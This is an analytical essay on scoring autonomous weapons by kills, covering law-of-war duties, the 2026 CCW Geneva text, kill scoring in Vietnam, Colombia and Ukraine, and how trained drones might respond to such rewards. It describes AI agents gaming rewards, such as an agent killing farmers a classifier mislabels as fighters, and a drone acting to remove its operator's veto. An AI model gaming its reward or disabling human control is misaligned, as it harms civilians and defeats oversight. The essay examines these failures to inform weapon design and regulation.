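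Adding up rewards over a mission causes another difficulty, because lawyers judge proportionality attack by attack. An agent might kill three soldiers and a civilian at a checkpoint, for a total of −20, because destroying the checkpoint lets it reach a convoy worth 100 points. Kills in a later attack then offset the civilian's death. Some reasoning of this sort is lawful. Britain and several other states declared on joining the Protocol that military advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole, not only from isolated parts of it. But a separate ambush later in the day would be hard to count as part of the same attack. Constrained reinforcement learning with a limit per mission would not help much. If designers allow two civilian deaths per mission, the agent may cause both in attacking a target of little military value.

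The most promising arrangement leaves a person to judge what civilian harm would be excessive. For each planned attack, the commander would set the maximum harm that the target could justify on that day, and the software would treat it as a fixed limit. The software would still have to estimate the expected harm, which is difficult. If the drone encountered a target that its commander had not considered, it would have to request a decision or hold its fire.

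Article 57 adds duties of precaution. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least, and a small penalty in the reward for expected civilian harm will make an agent do that. Attackers must also call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, which can be written as a constraint that the software checks until the last moment.

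The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is hard to write as either a penalty or a fixed rule. Suppose a drone loses 50 points for killing a civilian and 2 points for the fuel used in a second pass over a building. If the second pass cuts the chance of killing a civilian from 10 to 7 per cent, it saves an expected 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 points, so the drone skips it although it was plainly feasible. Designers could require a second pass every time, but then the drone would make one even when the target was about to launch a missile.

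### Why following rules is hard for machines

Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point doubts that engineers appreciate how much skill it takes to follow a law. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, identifies three difficulties, which he does not consider insoluble. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

Rules come in very different kinds. A computer command gives an exact condition and an exact action, much like an instruction to rinse a dish and put it in the dishwasher if the dishwasher is empty. "You should always treat people with respect" covers countless situations without describing any of them. Laws mostly fall between these extremes, and they may permit, require or forbid. The Protocol's rules also vary, since one works as a constraint, another as a tie-breaker, and the ban on denying quarter as a test of the whole plan.

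Another difficulty is that the law's wording is vague. For attacks at sea or from the air, Article 57 also requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Schieman points out that this rule is very strict if "reasonable" is read demandingly and requires almost nothing if it is read laxly. He has the same trouble teaching his son "Don't hit people", because he cannot fully list the exceptions, and adding "unless it is strictly necessary" only moves the vagueness to that phrase.

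The third difficulty is that rules have to be read together. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers generally take this to rule out assassination, which a reader could not work out from the word alone. Schieman quotes a 1956 US Army manual that interprets the article as also prohibiting "putting a price upon an enemy's head". An engineer reading that phrase might wonder whether a kill reward is illegal. It almost certainly isn't on this ground, because the ban concerns offers that tempt people to kill, and nobody is paid when a simulator records a reward. But the engineer would need to know the ban's purpose to reach that answer, and could easily get it wrong by reading the phrase literally.

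Rules can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that carry the red cross or red crescent. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Schieman thinks these orders were legally justifiable, but they conflicted with the reason for protecting ambulances. A machine would need some way to weigh the orders against that reason, and commanders at different levels may weigh them differently.

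One objection is that a weapon's behaviour need only comply with the law, even if the weapon doesn't follow the law in this demanding sense. Engineers could train it on many examples of lawful conduct without writing down a rule. Schieman has some sympathy with this objection but gives two kinds of reply. The philosophical one, taken from Paul Boghossian, is that an agent follows a rule only if it accepts the rule and acts because of it. This distinction may matter when a court judges a soldier's guilt, but it matters much less to a civilian whom the weapon spares in either case.

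His practical reply is better. A machine trained on examples may learn something close to "never target civilians", such as "don't target civilians, other things being equal", and engineers can't inspect a neural network well enough to find out which. The agent that learned to avoid towns when its designers wanted it to heed refusals would be an example. He also argued that trained systems cope badly with situations unlike their training data. This point is weaker now, because language models have since become much better at handling unfamiliar cases, and Schieman expected that progress might come quickly. But engineers can't tell from this improvement which rule a model has learned.

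Some recent work approaches the law through cases instead of code. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, prepared a manual of realistic scenarios in which armed forces might use autonomous weapons in the air, on land or at sea, each with questions about the law. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the institute also planned four workshops on these scenarios for diplomats in Geneva in late August and early September 2026.

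The manual is meant for human analysts and could become a test for weapons only if lawyers first agreed on the answers. The readiness scores of Arkin and colleagues depend on lawyers in much the same way. Recording the scenarios on which experienced lawyers disagree would be useful. In those cases designers have no agreed limit to put into the software, so the weapon should refer the decision to a person.

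### Who checks the objective

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state does not have to publish the result, and no international body checks it.

The article does not mention training, but a reward function is some of the best evidence a reviewer could have. It would show what reward, if any, the agent gets when an enemy surrenders, what penalty it gets for a civilian death and whether enough kills can outweigh that penalty. The simulator's settings would show how many civilians the agent encountered in training. Retraining an agent on different rewards can change its behaviour completely even if the aircraft stays the same, so a careful state would review the agent again.

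The United States reviews weapons under its own rules, including Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, describes the January 2023 version as the most recent. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. It requires human judgement, which can be a person's decision about how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

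Its testing rules are more specific, and require a weapon to work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for more input, much like the arrangement that suits proportionality. If machine learning changes how the system operates, testers must evaluate it again.

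Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for "urgent military need", and Congress now requires notice of any waiver.

None of the requirements that the Congressional Research Service lists mentions the training reward. Reviewers would see its effects only to the extent that tests revealed them, and the main standard is whether the weapon does what its commander and operator intend. If a commander wanted drones to chase down every fleeing soldier, an agent with a kill reward might easily meet that standard, so reviewers would need to ask about the reward separately. In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on design and safety requirements for autonomous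 and semi-autonomous weapons. The bill went to the Armed Services Committee.

### The Geneva text of September 2026

Governments have also tried to agree on rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. After three years of drafting, a group of government experts adopted "elements" for a possible agreement on 5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is not binding.

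A few hours before the adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not its intended purpose, according to the United Nations transcript. It therefore covers both a drone trained to protect a convoy and one trained to maximise kills, if they can select and attack targets on their own. He also said that troops who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen the target themselves. If they name only a class of targets and the machine decides which members to attack, it still counts as an autonomous weapon.

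The draft that went into the final week had a paragraph on human judgement and control with four practical parts. Bonnie Docherty listed them in a statement that appears in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026):

- A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a person can assess whether its use meets legal obligations and ethical considerations.
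- Limits apply to the scale, duration and area of its use, the type of target and the number of attacks.
- Only a person can change its targets and the terms of its mission.
- People can deactivate or neutralise it.

These limits are outside the reward, and two apply directly to Hamilton's drone. A cap on the number of attacks would limit its score, and the ability to deactivate the weapon is the veto that the drone acted to remove.

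The group changed the text considerably in its last days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version still treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on weaker wording elsewhere. The final version refers only to the law of war where earlier drafts covered all international law, and it leaves out ethical considerations.

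The wording on control seems to have shifted too. Docherty had urged delegates to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Presenting the adopted report a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch spoke of "such control and human judgment", which suggests that "human" now applies only to judgment. If so, a government could argue that a geofence or an ethical governor counts as control. The transcripts come from speech-recognition software, so this is thin evidence for a point that may depend on one word. Türkiye's delegate did state for the record before the adoption that neither term creates a new legal standard or requires constant, direct human control.

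Two other deletions may matter more for a weapon that learns. The draft prohibited making autonomous weapons that nobody could lawfully use. In den Bosch removed that prohibition on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Chile and Cuba objected that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript. The final version also omits the draft's references to design and development, the stage at which engineers choose a reward.

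The other deletion is the July draft's requirement that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the ICRC called essential. The adopted text uses none of these four words. In den Bosch described a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. That is sensible, but a good test programme might meet it without anybody looking at the training code. Traceability would have given reviewers a stronger reason to demand a record of the reward function and of every change to it.

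States returned to the text at the CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Before it began, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a mandate to finish a treaty within a year. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's delegate had argued in September that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they can reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

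The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The group of experts has two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where one country cannot block a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare for talks outside the current framework. A treaty made that way would bind only the states that joined it, so the three that opposed binding rules in November could stay out.

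## What happened when people were scored by kills

Armed forces scored people by kills long before engineers built kill rewards for AI agents. American forces did so in Vietnam and Colombia's army in the 2000s, and Ukraine's drone units now earn points for confirmed strikes. In each case, officials or commanders chose a number as a proxy for success and gave soldiers incentives to raise it, much as the designer of a reward function does.

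### The body count in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam could not measure progress by an advancing front line, because the United States was not trying to conquer North Vietnam and its South Vietnamese ally already nominally held the contested land. General William Westmoreland fought a war of attrition, aiming to kill communist soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and the army used the body count to show that it was winning. Given that strategy, the number of enemy dead was a reasonable proxy for progress.

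*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) quotes historians and veterans on the use of body counts in the Vietnam War. Senior officers set "production quotas" for their units, compared them using accounts of "debit" and "credit", and made a high count crucial for promotion. In one unit, a soldier with a confirmed kill got three days at the beach in Vung Tau. Other rewards included medals, extra beer and light duty at base.

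The units credited with kills also decided which of the dead had been enemies. In free-fire zones, American forces assumed that everyone they killed was a combatant, and they did not count civilians separately in their reports. Philip Caputo, a former Marine officer, gives the rule of thumb in his memoir *A Rumor of War*: "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC" (Viet Cong, the southern communist guerrillas). The first reports of the My Lai massacre listed murdered women and children as enemy dead.

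Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division's campaign in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, is the best-known example of a suspicious count. Official figures gave more than 10,000 enemy dead and 748 captured weapons, or fewer than one weapon for every 13 bodies. Guerrillas often carried away their comrades' rifles, so that ratio does not prove that the dead were civilians. The Army Inspector General's office provided stronger evidence when it estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. If most of those people died and were counted as enemy, about half of the claimed enemy dead were civilians.

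Officers also inflated the numbers after the shooting stopped. In a 1970 study of professionalism in the army, junior officers said that superiors had given them quotas and sent them out to recount until they had enough bodies. One company commander said his side lost 78 men in a battle and found 10 enemy bodies, and that Westmoreland changed the 10 to 475 for the official report.

Many generals distrusted the count too. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed 173 generals who had commanded in Vietnam and published the results in 1977. Of those who replied, 61 per cent said that the body count was "often inflated". A 1991 *Los Angeles Times* article reported that the 61 per cent called it "grossly exaggerated", but in the historian Lewis Sorley's account of the survey, that phrase comes from one respondent's written comment. Generals who had lost a war had some reason to blame its statistics.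 But they had also read the reports for years, and few stood to gain by saying that their own army had lied.

The overall American body count may have been more accurate than the reports behind it. The Pentagon counted 950,765 communist dead from 1965 to 1974, though its officials thought this about 30 per cent too high. Vietnam's defence ministry gives 849,018 military dead from 1955 to 1975, a third of them from non-combat causes, and more than 300,000 soldiers remain missing. The American count included civilians and left out soldiers whose bodies were never found, so these two large errors may have partly cancelled out. Even an accurate count would not have made the strategy work, because nobody knew how many deaths would make North Vietnam stop, and it kept replacing its losses until it won.

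### Colombia's staged combat deaths

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in August 2002, after campaigning on the long war against left-wing guerrillas. He expanded the army and strengthened its incentives to fight. Over the next six years, soldiers lured civilians to remote places, killed them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas who had died in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives". The victims, who the soldiers knew were not guerrillas, were often homeless people, mentally ill people or petty criminals.

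Some of the rewards were informal, such as leave, medals and promotions. One soldier said his unit could expect 15 days' leave for a killing and that soldiers tried to "earn" leave before important holidays. A secret army directive of November 2005 added a price list for killing or capturing members of armed groups. These rewards were meant for civilian informants, but the directive did not exclude soldiers, and some collected them. The directive capped the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but set no limit for ordinary fighters. Nobody had to authorise an operation in advance, and soldiers could justify a killing with intelligence they produced afterwards.

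The UN's human rights office put the number of victims at up to 5,000 for the period. Colombia's peace tribunal, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, announced in February 2021 that soldiers had killed at least 6,402 people in this way between 2002 and 2008.

Acemoglu and colleagues, five economists, explain the killings with a model in which an officer can raise his score by two kinds of effort. Good effort kills real guerrillas. Bad effort kills civilians and disguises them. The army sees only the combined result:

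credited kills = real kills + α × false kills

α is the share of false kills that the officer can pass off as real, and it is higher where courts are weak. In the simplest version, good effort causes no accidental civilian deaths and neither kind of effort makes the other harder. The officer's best choices are then:

good effort = π × s / c₁

bad effort = π × s × α / c₂

The strength of the incentive is s, π is how much the officer cares about the reward, and c₁ and c₂ measure how hard each kind of effort is for him. If π, s, c₁ and c₂ are all 1 and α is 0.5, good effort is 1 and bad effort is 0.5. Doubling s raises good effort to 2 and bad effort to 1. Halving α then brings bad effort back to 0.5 and leaves good effort at 2, so in this version better courts save civilians without weakening the fight against guerrillas.

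The full model also suggests a way to tell whether the civilians were murdered or killed by accident. If they had died by accident in real operations, weak courts would have let officers claim credit for their deaths too. Real operations would have earned officers more credit in places with weak courts, so guerrilla kills there should have risen faster along with false kills. If soldiers were murdering civilians for credit, false kills should have risen faster in those places, but real kills need not have.

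To test this, the team collected data on 893 municipalities for each year from 2000 to 2010. The counts of false kills came from a Jesuit research centre, which drew on press articles and reports from organisations on the ground, especially the clergy. The team measured the weakness of the courts by the share of complaints against public officials in the late 1990s that concerned judicial staff. It also recorded whether a colonel or a general led each army brigade. The army had nearly tripled in size and run short of generals, so it put colonels in charge of some brigades. Colonels had more to gain from a high count because their next promotion was the hardest step in an officer's career.

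| Average per municipality per year | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed and reported as rebels | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Rebels killed by government forces | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

False kills rose more than ninefold during the incentive period. They almost disappeared after a scandal over 22 men from Soacha, near Bogotá, forced the government to change the rules. The rise was larger where colonels led more of the brigades and where courts were weaker. Real kills did not rise faster where courts were weaker, which suggests that the false kills were more likely murders than accidents.

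Colonels and courts had modest effects. The estimates imply that if generals had led every brigade, there would have been about 6 per cent fewer deaths from false kills, or some 70 of the 1,181 in the data. If every municipality's courts had matched the best, there would have been about 9.5 per cent fewer. Either change would have altered the number of real rebels killed by only about 2 per cent. Differences in colonels and courts explain where the killing was worst, but account for little of the national rise. The incentives applied to the whole country at once, so the method cannot separate their overall effect from anything else that changed nationally in those years.

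Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal effects and that other changes over time could explain the pattern. Some of their checks are reassuring, since the municipalities were not already diverging before 2003 and the differences vanished after 2008, although colonels then led even more brigades. The result for colonels is weaker than the one for courts. It shrinks by 30 to 50 per cent when the team allows each municipality its own trend, and loses statistical significance without the control variables. The data also contain far fewer victims than the tribunal's count. If the clergy and the press missed more killings in places with weak courts, the study understates how much courts mattered.

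A colonel in one brigade's special unit confessed to 57 false positives and said the brigade's commander wanted it to top the army's ranking by kills. The commander set goals for kills, and those who missed them lost their posts. A general then took over the brigade, investigated the reported deaths and dismissed the colonel who later confessed. Reported kills fell from 181 a year to 60.

The study found no gain in security. Where the incentives should have been strongest, guerrilla and paramilitary attacks did not fall faster than elsewhere, and government attacks on armed groups became less frequent. The study compared municipalities, so it cannot rule out a national benefit. Guerrilla attacks across the country fell by about two thirds between the first two periods in the table, and the army killed far fewer rebels once the incentives ended, which a defender of the policy could cite as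 evidence that it worked. But real kills had not risen with the incentives, and the guerrillas were withdrawing to remoter areas during those years, which could account for much of the fall in attacks.

### Ukraine's ePoints

Ukraine tried out its Army of Drones Bonus programme in 2024 and linked it to the state's Brave1 Market in August 2025. The officials who award the points work outside the units that claim them, unlike most of the people who counted kills in Vietnam and Colombia. The full list of point values is secret, but officials and journalists have disclosed some of them. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* gives the values for equipment, and Firstpost's *How Ukraine rewards troops engaged in war*, citing the New York Times, gives those for wounding and capturing soldiers.

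| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Killing an infantryman | 2 at first, 6 by July 2025, 12 after September 2025 |
| Wounding an infantryman | 8 |
| Capturing a soldier | 120 |
| Damaging or immobilising a tank | 20 |
| Destroying a tank | 40 |
| Destroying a multiple rocket launcher | Up to 50 |

In April 2026 the ministry began awarding twice as many points for killing a Russian drone operator as for killing an infantryman. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* reports that units also earn points for reconnaissance, mine-laying and evacuation. The ministry also removed the distance-from-the-front limit on reconnaissance of drone crews. Snipers, mobile air defence groups and army aviation joined the scheme in 2026.

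Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) reports that National Guard units had accumulated more than 1.7 million points by November, equivalent to $195 million, or about $115 a point. At that rate, a unit earns roughly $1,400 of equipment for killing an infantryman and almost $14,000 for taking a prisoner.

Ukraine awards 120 points for capturing a soldier and 12 for killing one. Captures score higher for a practical reason, since Ukraine can use prisoners in later exchanges, an analyst told the BBC. Ignoring costs and risks, a unit does better by attempting a capture whenever its chance of success is above one in ten. In the Philippines, by contrast, a police officer told Amnesty International that headquarters secretly paid his unit for each drug suspect killed, and that "there's no incentive for arresting". A drone crew that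 sees a lone soldier may have no way to capture him, and Ukraine's figures do not show how many points came from prisoners, so it is hard to tell how much the higher value changes what units do.

A Ukrainian unit must support each claim with at least two videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*. Analysts in Kyiv then decide whether the unit only hit the target or destroyed it. This is a much better check than an officer's word. It would have caught many of the false reports from Vietnam, though probably not a killing in Colombia where soldiers had carefully staged the scene for investigators.

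Emil Kastehelmi, of the Finnish military analysis group Black Bird, told the Post that Ukraine's casualty reports do not separate the dead from the wounded, and that some of the wounded may return to the fight. Ukraine's defence ministry, in its summary *“Army of Drones Bonus” program delivers results*, counted 240,000 Russian personnel "killed or critically wounded" in 2025, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026) reported the same figure as 240,000 "confirmed kills".

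**What officials credit to the points.** Mykhailo Fedorov ran the scheme as digital minister and then as defence minister, a post he lost in July 2026, according to Loughborough University's *How warfare has been ‘gamified’ in Ukraine*. Euromaidan Press, reporting on a *Politico* article, quotes him as saying that raising the reward for an infantryman from two points to six doubled the number of enemy soldiers destroyed within a month. The count kept rising after the next increase, in September 2025. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* gives 18,000 for that month, twice the figure for October 2024. In *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026), the defence ministry reported a record of more than 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in March 2026.

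The points plausibly contributed, but the figures cannot show how much. Russia's turn to small infantry groups, which had prompted the September increase, also gave drone crews more people to hit. The Post notes that Russian losses also tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less cover. More units were joining the programme, so more of their hits entered the count, and by April 2026 nearly 95 per cent of the units that fly drones had enrolled. A change that reaches everyone at once leaves no comparison group, which is also a weakness of Colombia's data. The ministry could easily fix this by introducing a new point value in some sectors a month before the others.

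The scheme's value as a supply system is clearer. Laichter reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment through the marketplace in its first year, and that more than 400 units received about 500,000 items. Units choose what suits their part of the front, and the state learns which products they want. The state could provide the same benefit without counting kills, by giving units a budget to spend.

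Soldiers the BBC interviewed disagreed about the scheme. One, callsign Jack, said his exhausted comrades found it a decent motivation. Another, Dymytro, complained that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. A second strike on a damaged tank can make sense, since the enemy may repair it. But the unit earns points even if nobody was going to recover the tank, and it uses a drone that may have been needed for another target.

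Two US Army lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the scheme can support the law of war, because each film gives investigators a record and having to submit evidence gives units a reason to attack lawfully. They also warn that a unit may not submit film of a questionable strike, and that the wish for points may lead it to strike on incomplete intelligence. They add that shortages of munitions discourage careless attacks, but successful units earn more munitions, so this deterrent is weakest for the units that score most.

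The lawyers assume that Ukraine awards points only for lawful strikes, and they note that the system does not seem designed as a way to question operational decisions. In one strike the Post describes, the drone's camera filmed a Russian soldier throwing his hands above his head and starting to run before the video cut out. A second video showed his body. The gesture may have been panic, as the Post took it to be, and a soldier who runs away has not clearly surrendered. But the two videos were enough to establish the hit, and an analyst who checks only whether a soldier is dead has no reason to consider whether he was trying to surrender.

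Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, has also set a target for the total. In January 2026 he called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", because Russia could not replace that many. Westmoreland pursued the same strategy in Vietnam, though Ukraine has better cameras to record kills. Ukraine is defending its own territory and can stop Russian advances by killing the soldiers who make them, so its count is closer to its real goal than the American count was in Vietnam. Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Post that killing infantry would not be enough to win the war. Franz-Stefan Gady, of the Center for a New American Security, accepted that Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited, but said that it would not run out of men.

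### From strike videos to trained machines

Points are starting to influence which machines Ukraine uses. Its Defence Ministry awards extra points for innovative uses of unmanned systems, so that good tactics spread faster. When it raised the points for destroying jet-powered drones in December 2026, it said it wanted units to adopt fast interceptors and autonomous turrets, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Defence Ministry incentivizes troops to destroy Geran drones*. Crews can therefore earn more points by handing part of the work to a machine, and they keep the points.

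The videos are also used to train AI. In April 2026 the defence ministry said verified strike data from the scheme were already helping to train AI models with partner countries. The month before, Ukraine had opened a platform that lets allies train models without receiving sensitive data. Fedorov said the platform held millions of annotated images, according to The Star's *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, puts the archive at more than two million hours of combat drone footage, growing by over five terabytes a day.

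Training a model on these videos, for example to recognise a tank, does not reward it for kills, but the points affect which videos exist. Crews film what earns points and submit what will pass verification, so the verified footage will contain many clear shots of lone infantrymen and few cases in which a crew was unsure about a target and did not attack. The wider archive may correct some of this if it includes flights that ended without an attack.

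If developers used verified strikes as a reward, the people or software checking the videos would become part of the reward function. Soldiers in Vietnam and Colombia raised their scores largely by misreporting whom they had killed. An agent in a simulator cannot do this, because the simulator itself records what the agent destroys. But if a sensor counts the kills, an agent can learn to produce the readings that earn the reward, as the robotic hand did when it got between the camera and the object.

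Suppose that a classifier watches a drone's video and awards 10 points when it recognises a dead fighter. In an hour, the drone can find six fighters by searching woodland, or 60 farmers by searching open fields. Killing the fighters earns 60 points. If the classifier mistakes one dead farmer in five for a fighter, killing the farmers earns 60 × 0.2 × 10 = 120 points, so training favours it. This can happen without the drone having any idea of cheating, as long as it tries both places and gets more reward in the fields.

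A penalty can fix this if the classifier is good enough. If the agent loses 50 points for every dead farmer the classifier recognises, each attack on a farmer is worth an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 50 = −38 points. Philip Alston, a UN investigator, reported estimates that up to 98.5 per cent of alleged killings by Colombia's security forces went unpunished. If the classifier missed the same share of dead farmers, each attack would be worth 0.985 × 10 − 0.015 × 50 = 9.1 points, and the penalty would have to exceed about 657 points to bring the value below zero. The Colombian finding about courts therefore applies to machines too, and it probably matters more for them, because a soldier who considers murdering a civilian may also feel guilt or disgust, while an agent's only penalty for a false kill is the one its designers put into the reward.

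Acemoglu and colleagues quote the economist Canice Prendergast, who advises against paying for performance when the same person "both diagnoses and cures the problem". Colombian soldiers decided who was a guerrilla and then earned rewards for killing him. A drone that identifies and kills its own targets combines the same two roles. If its classifier also decides whether a kill counts, the reward will not correct a tendency to misidentify people as fighters. Designers can avoid this by having a separate system with different sensors count the kills.

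ePoints also resemble a reward function in their use of reward shaping, because they reward reconnaissance and evacuation, which are useful steps that destroy nothing. Fedorov told the BBC that when officials change the values, they "can see how motivation changes". Engineers do much the same when they change an agent's reward and watch how it behaves. Soldiers, however, can respond to a new value the day they hear about it, whereas a drone with a fixed policy has to be retrained first.

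Crews and trained agents would probably also respond differently to the fivefold points for jet-powered drones. Suppose a crew has one interceptor left and an ordinary drone is flying towards a power station. The crew will probably fire, because it knows the points are there to help protect things like power stations. An agent trained on the same two point values would hold its interceptor whenever it expected a better than one in five chance of a jet drone, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. Designers would have to include the power station in the agent's reward for it to make the same choice as the crew.

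The main benefit that soldiers described does not carry over to an AI agent, which never tires and needs no encouragement. An agent also does not compete for prestige. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study of Second World War fighter pilots in which competition for status raised the death rate among the less skilled. Ukraine publishes a ranking of its units, and Petrov reports that officials study the top units for good practice and look for ways to improve the lowest-ranked ones. An agent would accept excessive risk only if its reward penalised its own loss too lightly, as some of the published air-combat rewards do.

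An agent has no career to advance, but the people around it do. A colonel who needs a high count for promotion could lower the certainty his drones require before they fire, or press his operators to approve more strikes. Either could raise the count without anyone planting a rifle on a body. A company that sells through the Brave1 Market also has a reason to favour hits that show clearly on video over those that are hard to prove, such as a hit on a gun hidden in a trench, which the Kyiv analysts find hardest to verify. If its engineers train an agent on verified hits, the agent will also learn to favour exposed targets, though nobody on the team decided that hidden guns mattered less.
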